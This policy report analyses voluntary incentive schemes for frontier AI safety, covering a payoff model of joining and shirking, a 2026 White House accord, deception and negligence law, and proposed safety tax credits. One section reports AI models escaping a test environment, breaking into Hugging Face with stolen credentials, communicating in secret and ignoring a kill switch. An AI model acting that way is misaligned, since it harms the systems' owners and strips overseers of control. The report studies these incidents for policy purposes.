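# Voluntary incentive schemes for AI safety: what leads developers to adopt safety measures

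## How voluntary incentive schemes work and why AI developers might need them

A voluntary incentive scheme offers a benefit to companies that choose to join and take specified measures that no law requires. Governments, trade associations and campaigning organisations have run such schemes since the 1950s, many of them in environmental protection. The most widely adopted environmental scheme, ISO 14001, covers how a company manages its effects on the environment. Potoski and Prakash's research review, *Green Clubs* (2013), counted 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries as of 2010. In AI, such schemes would apply to frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The benefit might be money, a government contract, protection from lawsuits or a good name. The measures might include testing a model for dangerous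 abilities before release or guarding it against theft.

"Voluntary" here means only that no law requires a company to join. Potoski and Prakash count participation as voluntary even when outsiders use legal means to push a firm into it. By the same reasoning, a developer that joins under the threat of binding regulation if voluntary action falls short has still joined voluntarily.

Which safety measures count as voluntary changes as the law changes. In September 2023 AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it will do once the models reach given levels of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by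 the think tank CSIS, finds that safety frameworks are among the measures that keep recurring, and that the bills that have become law are the modest ones that mirror what industry already does. Where a law requires a framework, publishing one is compliance, so a voluntary scheme has to reward something more. Other practices are still voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, tests unreleased models with their developers' consent, and every major US frontier lab takes part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

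### The four parts of a scheme

A scheme needs requirements for participants and a reward for meeting them. It also needs verification, in which someone other than the developer checks that the measures are in place and work, and a consequence for participants that fail.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes standards for safety and security, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. A standard here is a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, like those other industries have for food contaminants or aircraft testing. It need not be a formal technical document. Brundage prefers a US federal law with fines, but the framework also accommodates people who favor positive incentives, including purchasing requirements set by governments or companies,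 investors' checks before large loans, insurers' criteria, scorecards for consumers, and conditions on importing restricted hardware. Brundage would like several to operate at once, since a company that is unconcerned about its insurance premium may still worry about litigation.

Brundage's first source of evidence is what companies disclose about themselves. Some information is too sensitive to publish, so outside assessors have to examine it instead. Their work can range from simple tests through a public product to full audits of training data and internal documents. Whistleblower protection provides some of the evidence that these sources miss, and the stronger it is, the more outsiders can infer from an absence of complaints.

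Brundage's "incentives" are worth splitting into a reward and a consequence of failure, because many schemes have had only one of the two. Delmas and Keller (2005) observed that most voluntary environmental programmes lacked explicit sanctions for free riders, companies that benefit from a scheme's good reputation, or from the scheme preventing regulation, without bearing the cost.

Someone also has to run the scheme. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared security regimes in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that compliance suffers when any one of leadership, institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement is weak. The study had too little data on actual security performance to determine which kind of regime protects best, so its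 finding is mostly about compliance. Here, "administrative capacity" means the capacity the study describes, which is the authority, staff, expertise and access that an operator has for setting requirements, checking that they are met and acting on failures.

### Why a developer may do too little

A profit-seeking company spends on safety until the next dollar would bring back less than a dollar. If an accident would mainly harm people outside the company, the company misses much of the benefit of preventing it, so it spends too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this mismatch and adds that it is worst where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that a company selling access to its AI model may underinvest in preventing even everyday errors, because its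 customers do not pay it for the full value of the safety work.

Safety work also takes time, and a company that reaches the market late can lose its lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, examined how this affects the ordinary incentives to make safe products in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They noted that most industries rely on the market, liability law and regulation for these incentives, and gave reasons to expect each to be weaker for AI.

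A market rewards safety only if buyers can recognise it. Buyers of AI systems mostly cannot, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to judge safety when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible, and it does nothing to protect people who never bought the product.

Liability works poorly for harms that can't be traced to a single company, such as a general loss of trust in online sources. It also works poorly for very large disasters. Once the damage exceeds what a company and its insurer could pay, a larger disaster costs the company no more than a smaller one, so the company has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

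Regulation can correct both failures, but regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that its own makers struggle to interpret, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that little AI-specific regulation existed. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* now points to frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Still, if CSIS is right that the laws that pass are the ones that mirror industry practice, they do more to stop developers from weakening their safety practices than to make them improve those practices.

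Competition then weakens whatever incentive is left. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. Drug companies also care about speed to market but do not race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies pay for a larger share of their safety failures.

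The paper acknowledges that its argument depends on a real advantage to being first. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that this often outweighs the head start. The paper therefore presents its analysis as one of pessimistic scenarios. It also treats companies as if they were motivated only by profit, though it rejects that view and warns that talking about companies this way can make it true.

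Evidence published since 2019 mostly fits the pessimistic case, though none of it is decisive. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. They were volunteers in a game, not executives, but AI executives describe their own position in similar terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", and looked to legislation that would either bind companies or otherwise reward the research. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American developers shared the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no lab could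 risk slowing down alone. In September the heads of several leading labs backed slowing down together, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which also records the suspicion that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. Companies that say they would be safer if their rivals were too may be sincere, but they are also justifying their own inaction.

Competition can raise or lower spending on safety, depending on who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, rivalry among the firms that build products on top of an AI model tends to raise their safety spending, because an embarrassing error harms them directly. That model deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. When the harm falls on outsiders, labs have an incentive to spend less on safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of this incentive: each lab bears only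 part of the hazard, and labs compete for the lead.

An incentive scheme tries to change this calculation from outside. Askell and colleagues set out a game between two companies, each deciding whether to develop responsibly without being sure what the other will do. A company is more likely to cooperate if:

- it trusts the other to cooperate
- it expects more from mutual cooperation
- it stands to lose less by cooperating alone
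- it stands to gain less by exploiting the other's restraint
- it expects a worse result if both defect

They suggest social, economic and legal incentives that could shift these, along with some specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. They concede that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, and that rivals may not be able to tell whether a company has kept its word.

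### Join, shirk or stay out

Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, separate two decisions that are easy to run together. A firm decides whether to join a scheme, and once inside it decides whether to keep the rules or shirk. Joining is participation. Carrying out the promised measures afterwards is follow-through. Four quantities are enough to describe the choice:

- **R** is the reward, meaning whatever the developer gets as a participant that it would not get outside.
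- **C** is the net cost of carrying out the measures. It includes money, staff and lost time, minus any benefit the work brings to the product, and it counts only work the developer would not have done anyway.
- **p** is the probability that the operator catches a participant that shirks.
- **F** is any penalty on top of losing the reward.

A developer that stays out of the scheme gains and loses nothing. If it joins and follows through, it gets R − C. If it joins and shirks, it saves C but has probability p of losing R and paying F, so on average it gets R − p(R + F). A developer therefore joins and follows through only if R is greater than C, which makes this better than staying out, and p(R + F) is greater than C, which makes it better than shirking.

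The numbers below are illustrative and describe no actual scheme.

| Case | C | R | F | p | Payoff if it follows through | Payoff if it shirks | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 75 | Joins and shirks |
| Better checks | 100 | 150 | 0 | 0.7 | 50 | 45 | Joins and follows through |
| Weak checks plus a penalty | 100 | 150 | 60 | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | Joins and follows through |
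| Work already done | about 0 | 150 | 0 | 0.5 | about 150 | 75 | Collects the reward and changes nothing |
| Costly measures, no penalty | 200 | 150 | 0 | 0.7 | −50 | 45 | Joins and shirks |
| Costly measures plus a penalty | 200 | 150 | 100 | 0.7 | −50 | −25 | Stays out |

With weak checks, the developer shirks even though the reward is well above the cost of the safety measures, because p(R + F) is 75 and the measures cost 100. Increasing p to 0.7 raises that figure to 105, so the developer adopts the measures. The operator could get the same result by leaving p at 0.5 and raising the reward above 200. But unlike better checks, this would mean giving a larger reward to every participant, including those that would have adopted the measures anyway.

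If there is no penalty and the operator might miss a shirker, joining and shirking always leaves a company better off than staying out, so a long list of members is weak evidence of compliance. A penalty keeps out a company that never meant to comply, as in the last row, so adding one can improve the scheme even as it shrinks the membership. Without a penalty, a scheme can sustain only measures that cost less than p times R. An operator that keeps tightening its requirements without improving its checks or raising its reward will eventually turn honest participants into shirkers.

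The developer that had already done the safety work is harder to deal with, because it passes every check and takes the reward. The scheme's additionality, the part of a participant's safety effort that would not have happened without the scheme, is zero for this developer. An evaluator who compared members with non-members would find the members safer and might credit the scheme for what is really a selection effect, since the members were already safer before they joined.

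The model leaves a good deal out. It assumes that firms weigh costs against benefits, but Potoski and Prakash describe two other accounts of shirking. In one, professional norms and peer pressure keep firms honest, with little need for sanctions. In the other, firms break the rules because they lack the skills or information to follow them, and catching them more often does not provide either. The model also leaves out that rewards can fail to arrive, for example when customers do not pay more for a certified product, and that costs can change. CNAS (2025), a think-tank report on the US government's preparedness for AI, predicts that voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the government will prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive. In the model's terms, a developer that follows through when C is 100 may stop when C reaches 110, even if neither the developer's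 character nor the scheme has changed.

### Three features of design

The value of p depends mostly on the operator's administrative capacity, which includes both how often it checks and whether its checks can find faults. Mitch and colleagues cite evaluations of the scanning tools that assessors use for payment-card security. Some tools missed known weaknesses, and firms with serious unfixed flaws received certificates. Checking is harder for frontier AI, because an operator may need access to models and documents that a developer has good commercial reasons to keep private.

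R depends on the size and kind of the reward, and only the part that outsiders cannot share counts. If a scheme prevents a strict law, every developer benefits whether or not it joined, so preventing the law gives an individual company little reason to join. Potoski and Prakash therefore treat these schemes as clubs, whose central benefit is a good reputation that only members can use. They also note that a more demanding club confers a better reputation but costs more to belong to, so fewer firms join, and that membership no longer distinguishes a firm once every firm has joined.

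C depends partly on the status of the targeted developers, meaning their size, market position, public visibility and earlier safety record. A small company may have no staff to spare for compliance. A leader with a rival close behind gives up more by pausing to test than one with a comfortable margin. The developer's existing work and the measure the scheme asks for also matter. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, which began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. None was specifically about the safety of many AI systems interacting, and the paper predicted little increase in companies' incentive to study it. A reward for the feedback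 research would largely have paid for work that was happening anyway.

Status also affects how much a developer's participation matters. If the most serious risks come from the few most capable models, a scheme that enrols ten minor companies but not the leader leaves most of the risk unaddressed. Status also affects R, since a well-known company has more reputation to protect, while an obscure one may have more to gain from a respected endorsement.

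Proposals for AI differ mainly in what they use as R and who checks compliance. In a pledge, developers make public promises, and the reward is good standing with customers, employees and governments. A payment scheme offers money or something close to it, such as a subsidy, a tax credit, a contract or computing power. Legal protection is usually a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for developers who meet a stated standard. An industry body offers membership as the benefit and leaves much of the policing to other developers, and insurers sometimes set their own terms. Many proposals combine these, and some add a law that applies to developers that decline to take part or fail to comply.

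## The case for public pledges enforced by reputation

A public pledge is the easiest kind of voluntary scheme to set up because it needs no budget, new law or new agency. Supporters expect developers to keep their pledges mainly to protect their reputations, and partly because of existing laws against false promises and negligence.

The central example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Donald Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed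 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### What the companies promised in 2026

The accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped from testing. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that it emerged in August that the models had been communicating in secret, and that OpenAI paused testing in September after an agent, a model working on its own, ignored a "kill switch". Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission,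 and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links these disclosures to the accord's wording on models that hack.

Amodei had called for slower development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Trump dismissed their warnings as a hoax. The document the companies signed covers checks on models but not the pace of development.

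Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the longest quotations from the accord. The September text contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

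| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
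| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that faults get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

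Much is still unsettled. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company picks its own. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, finds no clear penalty for missing a date and reports that the task force will deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Some of the White House wording is also noncommittal. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

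### Why supporters prefer a pledge to a rule

The most obvious advantage of public pledges is speed. The companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress remained at an impasse over AI legislation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. A document that signatories can revise at their next meeting has some advantage if legislative proposals can go out of date before Congress acts on them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and not "the only thing we will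 ever do".

Supporters also think that developers know best how to check their own models. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to examine such complex systems, and praised the "tremendous self-policing" already under way. Huang said that safety and innovation don't conflict, because the companies are building technology for both.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a more careful version of the argument. Rules that apply before any harm occurs can catch a faulty process early, but they tend to be too prescriptive. Under the accord, a developer has to show that its process is sound, and an auditor with technical expertise tests that claim. The developer chooses the auditor, so the government does not need to license auditors, which avoids the usual problems of licensing. If something still goes wrong, the audit record should help a court distinguish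 recklessness from a true accident or a risk that the best practice of the time missed.

The policy analyst Peter Wildeford argued against premature rules in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* in February 2025, before the accord existed. He pointed to the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take over four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that an environmental law might be expected to help. A voluntary trial shows whether a practice works before a legislature makes it compulsory. Aviation developed this way, with airlines adopting practices through their associations and regulators later building on them.

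Wildeford, however, supports pledges only as a stage on the way to binding rules, because aviation had decades to go through that process and could learn from its crashes, and AI may allow neither. The Trump administration treats pledges, at least for now, as a substitute for binding rules. The accord may also have had low additionality when it was signed. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to rules similar to what they were already doing. A defender could reply that a public promise makes an existing practice harder to drop when it becomes expensive, but that depends on what happens to a company that drops it.

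### How a promise can acquire force

Trump called the accord "morally binding". If a developer breached it, customers could also move to a rival, employees could leave or talk to journalists, and investors could pay less for its shares. Wildeford adds that a company that makes a pledge knows the public and the government are watching, so backsliding risks outrage and then government action. This works only if they do pay attention, because a pledge has no operator making regular checks.

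Some of these channels exist, since employees' concerns reach the press and investors hear about the risks. Duball describes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Neither case shows that a developer changed its safety practices as a result.

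#### False promises under consumer law

A public pledge also exposes a company to laws against deception, mainly Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act in the United States. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means, roughly, that it could affect the consumer's decision. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent auditor checks its models, the government could act without a law requiring audits. It would have to show that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to customers. This is why the Cato Institute thinks self-regulation can still have "teeth".

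The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seems willing to use the power. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" under the current administration, in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false statements about them. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC spokesperson confirmed to Walker that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some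 of their marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare the companies' claims with their conduct.

The inquiry shows that safety claims can prompt an investigation, but it began weeks before the accord, so the government was not enforcing the accord. State governments have gone further. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, seeking civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that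 the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. These allegations rest on OpenAI's own statements about safety, not on the accord.

Deception law works better for specific promises than for vague ones. "We have hired an external auditor" is true or false, but "Our internal controls are robust" is much harder to disprove, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would determine what "robust" means. A company that says it "will aim" to do something has promised still less. A developer that says nothing about safety has made no claim to test, so heavy enforcement could lead companies to promise less, or more vaguely.

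There is also some doubt about who would enforce the accord. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC. The Cato Institute, by contrast, worries that officials could punish a developer with little justification because the accord sets no limits on the government's role.

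#### Published practice in negligence cases

A pledge can matter in a negligence suit even when nobody has lied. The person suing has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. No statute spells out what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so a court would look partly at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains that a practice can become evidence of reasonable care if experts endorse it and it becomes common in the industry, even if it isn't universal. If five developers have outside auditors test their controls and a sixth does not, a person harmed by the sixth company's model can cite the other five as evidence that the sixth failed to take reasonable care.

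Wildeford draws here on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. They describe three situations in which a developer might be liable: careless development lets a model create a damaging computer worm, a system pursues its goal in a harmful way, or the developer leaves out reasonable safeguards against malicious users.

The Cato Institute suggests that courts could come to treat the accord as a legal custom, which would extend it to new laboratories that never signed. This is an advantage over reputation and consumer law. The institute also expects a delay, since the question would have to be litigated, and notes that smaller companies would then be subject to standards they did not help write.

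Common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, though. In a 1932 US case, *The T. J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable. By the same logic, AI developers could not protect themselves from liability just by agreeing on a low standard. Keeping to the accord would not guarantee a defence either. The Cato Institute points out that nobody knows whether a good audit would keep the government from taking legal action.

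### Adding regular public reports

All of these mechanisms work only if outsiders know what a developer is doing. The G7's Hiroshima process is meant to provide that knowledge by combining a pledge with regular reports. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life and reporting publicly on its capabilities and limits. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting framework to go with the code. Participants answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers and asks participants to update them each year. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

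Because developers answer the same questions, a reader can compare their answers with each other and with those from a year earlier. A company that quietly abandons a practice has to change its answer, leave a false answer in place or stop reporting, and an attentive reader could notice any of these. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not verify them. The framework makes broken promises easier to find but does not require anyone to look for them. The 2026 accord is roughly the reverse, with an outside check but no duty to publish.

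### What happened to companies that missed their climate targets

The best test outside AI of whether anyone checks that pledges are kept comes from corporate climate policy. Many companies had publicly promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a set amount by 2020, which outsiders could check. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 of these companies and found that 88 (9%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome.

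The companies that missed their targets seem to have faced almost no consequences. The researchers found no significant stock market reaction and no significant change in the tone of media coverage, the companies' environmental scores, or environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets, by contrast, had brought significantly better media coverage and higher environmental scores. In terms of the model of joining and shirking, the companies got the reward when they made the promise and had little chance of losing it later.

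This is fairly strong evidence against relying on reputation alone. But the study covered only 88 failures, so it could have missed a small penalty. The targets also fell due in the first year of the pandemic, when journalists and investors were preoccupied. And about 60% of the companies did meet their targets, whether because they feared embarrassment, because the targets were easy or because they wanted the cuts anyway.

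Defenders of AI pledges can reply that six of the world's most closely watched companies are much easier to monitor than a thousand companies with emissions targets. Recent events give this some support, since AI companies have faced scrutiny that probably few companies faced for missing a climate target. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Two days later, as Walker notes, Florida's attorney general cited that report when asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI.

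Most of this attention, however, followed break-ins, which have victims who can raise the alarm. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. If a developer can overlook hundreds of agents leaving its own test environment, its customers are unlikely to notice a weakened internal control. A late or narrow audit also leaves no victim to report it. For promises about internal controls and audits, the missed climate targets are probably a better guide than the reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

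## The case for paying developers to invest in safety

Under a payment scheme, developers collect the money only after they do the safety work, so the scheme does not depend on anyone noticing a broken promise. It works only if the payer can tell safety work from other work.

The most developed proposal is *Racing to Safety* (2026), by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama. They argue that for every dollar AI labs spend on safety, they spend tens or even hundreds on capability research, which makes models more powerful, because the labs keep the rewards while the public bears the gravest risks. Their proposal would use the tax code to make safety research more profitable without penalising capability research. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) adds government purchasing and public honours as incentives.

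The argument is partly political. US policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that might slow American companies, but a tax credit doesn't slow companies down. Arbel also argues that paying for safety research would make sense even if policymakers were more open to regulation, because nobody yet knows exactly what a safety law should require, and research is a way to find out.

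### Four kinds of reward

| Reward | Who pays | What triggers it | Shortfall it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | A developer spends money on qualifying research | Developers underinvest because others get much of the benefit |
| Tax credit for customers | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | A business or individual buys a certified AI system | Buyers do not fully value safety when they compare products |
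| Purchase guarantees | Government agencies, as customers | A developer demonstrates leadership in safety | A company that shares a safety technique bears the cost while its rivals use it free |
| Public honours | The government, at little cost | An organisation makes a breakthrough in safety research | Engineers and companies compete for status mainly on capability |

Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of the article, lists qualifying costs for the research credit, such as alignment research, testing against deliberate attacks, interpreting models' decisions, and training staff in secure design.

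The customer credit would lower the price customers pay for certified services. Arbel's example is a 10% credit on each token, the unit of text by which developers usually charge. Foreign developers could qualify too, which would give the United States some influence over companies it cannot regulate. The certificate would cover properties such as resistance to attack and to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Arbel concedes that no comprehensive set of criteria exists and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

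Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" would give qualifying developers priority consideration for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. Although the proposal is called a purchase guarantee, a developer with priority could still sell nothing. The charter also would not stop rivals from copying a safety technique. Arbel's patent proposal addresses copying more directly by requiring the inventor to license the technique to everyone on fair terms while allowing a modest royalty.

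The honours would include a public safety leaderboard and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, inspired by the Baldrige quality award. Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake, but he warns in the same essay that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a lab could climb the leaderboard just by building a more capable model.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. In the model of joining and shirking, this increases the penalty for getting caught. The earlier draft also proposed extra taxes on companies whose systems fail safety standards. Those taxes would fall outside a voluntary scheme if they applied to companies that had never claimed the credit.

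### Why a credit might move a rich company

Arbel argues that a tax credit would help even though the leading developers do not lack money, because the problem is how they allocate it. Drug companies had plenty of money when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, but they were not spending it on rare diseases, and a tax credit shifted some of their spending there. At an AI lab, a research director has to decide which project gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. A credit makes the safety project cheaper relative to the alternative, however much money the company has. Arbel's example of the problem is OpenAI, which publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, he writes, later left the team with 1% to 2%.

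The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on the gap between the two projects' returns. Suppose a dollar of capability research brings the company $1.50 and a dollar of safety research brings it $1. A 25% credit cuts the cost of the safety research to 75 cents, so each dollar of the company's own money returns $1.33, which is still less than capability research returns. A credit of that size changes the decision only if the safety project would have returned at least three quarters as much as the capability project without it. When companies are competing for a very large prize, few safety projects may meet that threshold.

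Scarce chips make it harder for a tax credit to increase safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that, by the company's own account, demand has historically exceeded capacity. A credit refunds part of the price of a chip but does not supply another one in the short run, so a safety experiment has to take chips from capability research or from customers. The developer receives the same credit either way, but the effects differ. New capabilities still arrive on schedule if the chips come from customers. Taking them from capability research slows progress, which gives researchers more time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe but also means living with each level for longer.

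### How much of the credit buys new work

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the main rival design, a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, including alignment, security, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The US Treasury and its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless renewed.

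The group began lobbying Republicans in March 2025 to put the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The law Congress passed in July instead let companies deduct all domestic research costs immediately, as *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains. This deduction helps capability research as much as safety research.

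The group's proposal is unclear about how much its tax credit would be worth. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets a $10 million credit. A tax credit is normally subtracted from the tax owed, so this one would be worth the full $10 million. But Haykel describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21%. Haykel also suggests making the credit refundable or transferable, since an ordinary credit does little for a developer that is losing money and owes no tax.

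Haykel applies the 25% credit to all of the developer's qualifying spending, not just the increase. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year and would have spent $110 million this year without the credit. If the credit leads it to spend $130 million instead, the credit has added $20 million of research.

| Rule | Total credit | Paid for new work | Paid for work already planned | Public cost per dollar of new work |
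|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all qualifying spending, if it exceeds last year's | $32.5 million | $5 million | $27.5 million | $1.63 |
| 25% of spending above last year's level | $7.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $0.38 |

Both rules refund a quarter of each extra dollar the developer spends this year, so the example assumes that it responds to both in the same way. Under the first rule, about 85% of the money pays for research the developer would have done anyway, and it would have been cheaper for the government to buy the new research outright. Requiring the developer to spend more than last year does not help, because it already planned to.

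The existing US research credit is a precedent for the second rule. It applies to spending above a base amount, and qualifying costs include wages, supplies, some contract research and computer rental, according to Tax Notes Federal's *Research credit audits updates and considerations* (2026). The rate is up to 20%, or 14% under a simplified method. Much safety research probably already qualifies, along with capability research.

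Using last year's spending as the baseline creates another problem. The extra $20 million earns the developer $5 million in credit this year but raises next year's baseline by $20 million. If its spending keeps growing, it loses $5 million of credit next year, so it gains only a year's use of the money. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but safety budgets at a fast-growing company may double within a few years without any credit, and the credit would then pay for that growth. No simple formula can identify what a company would have spent without the credit, and the error is likely to be larger the faster the industry grows.

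### What cheaper computing power does to a race

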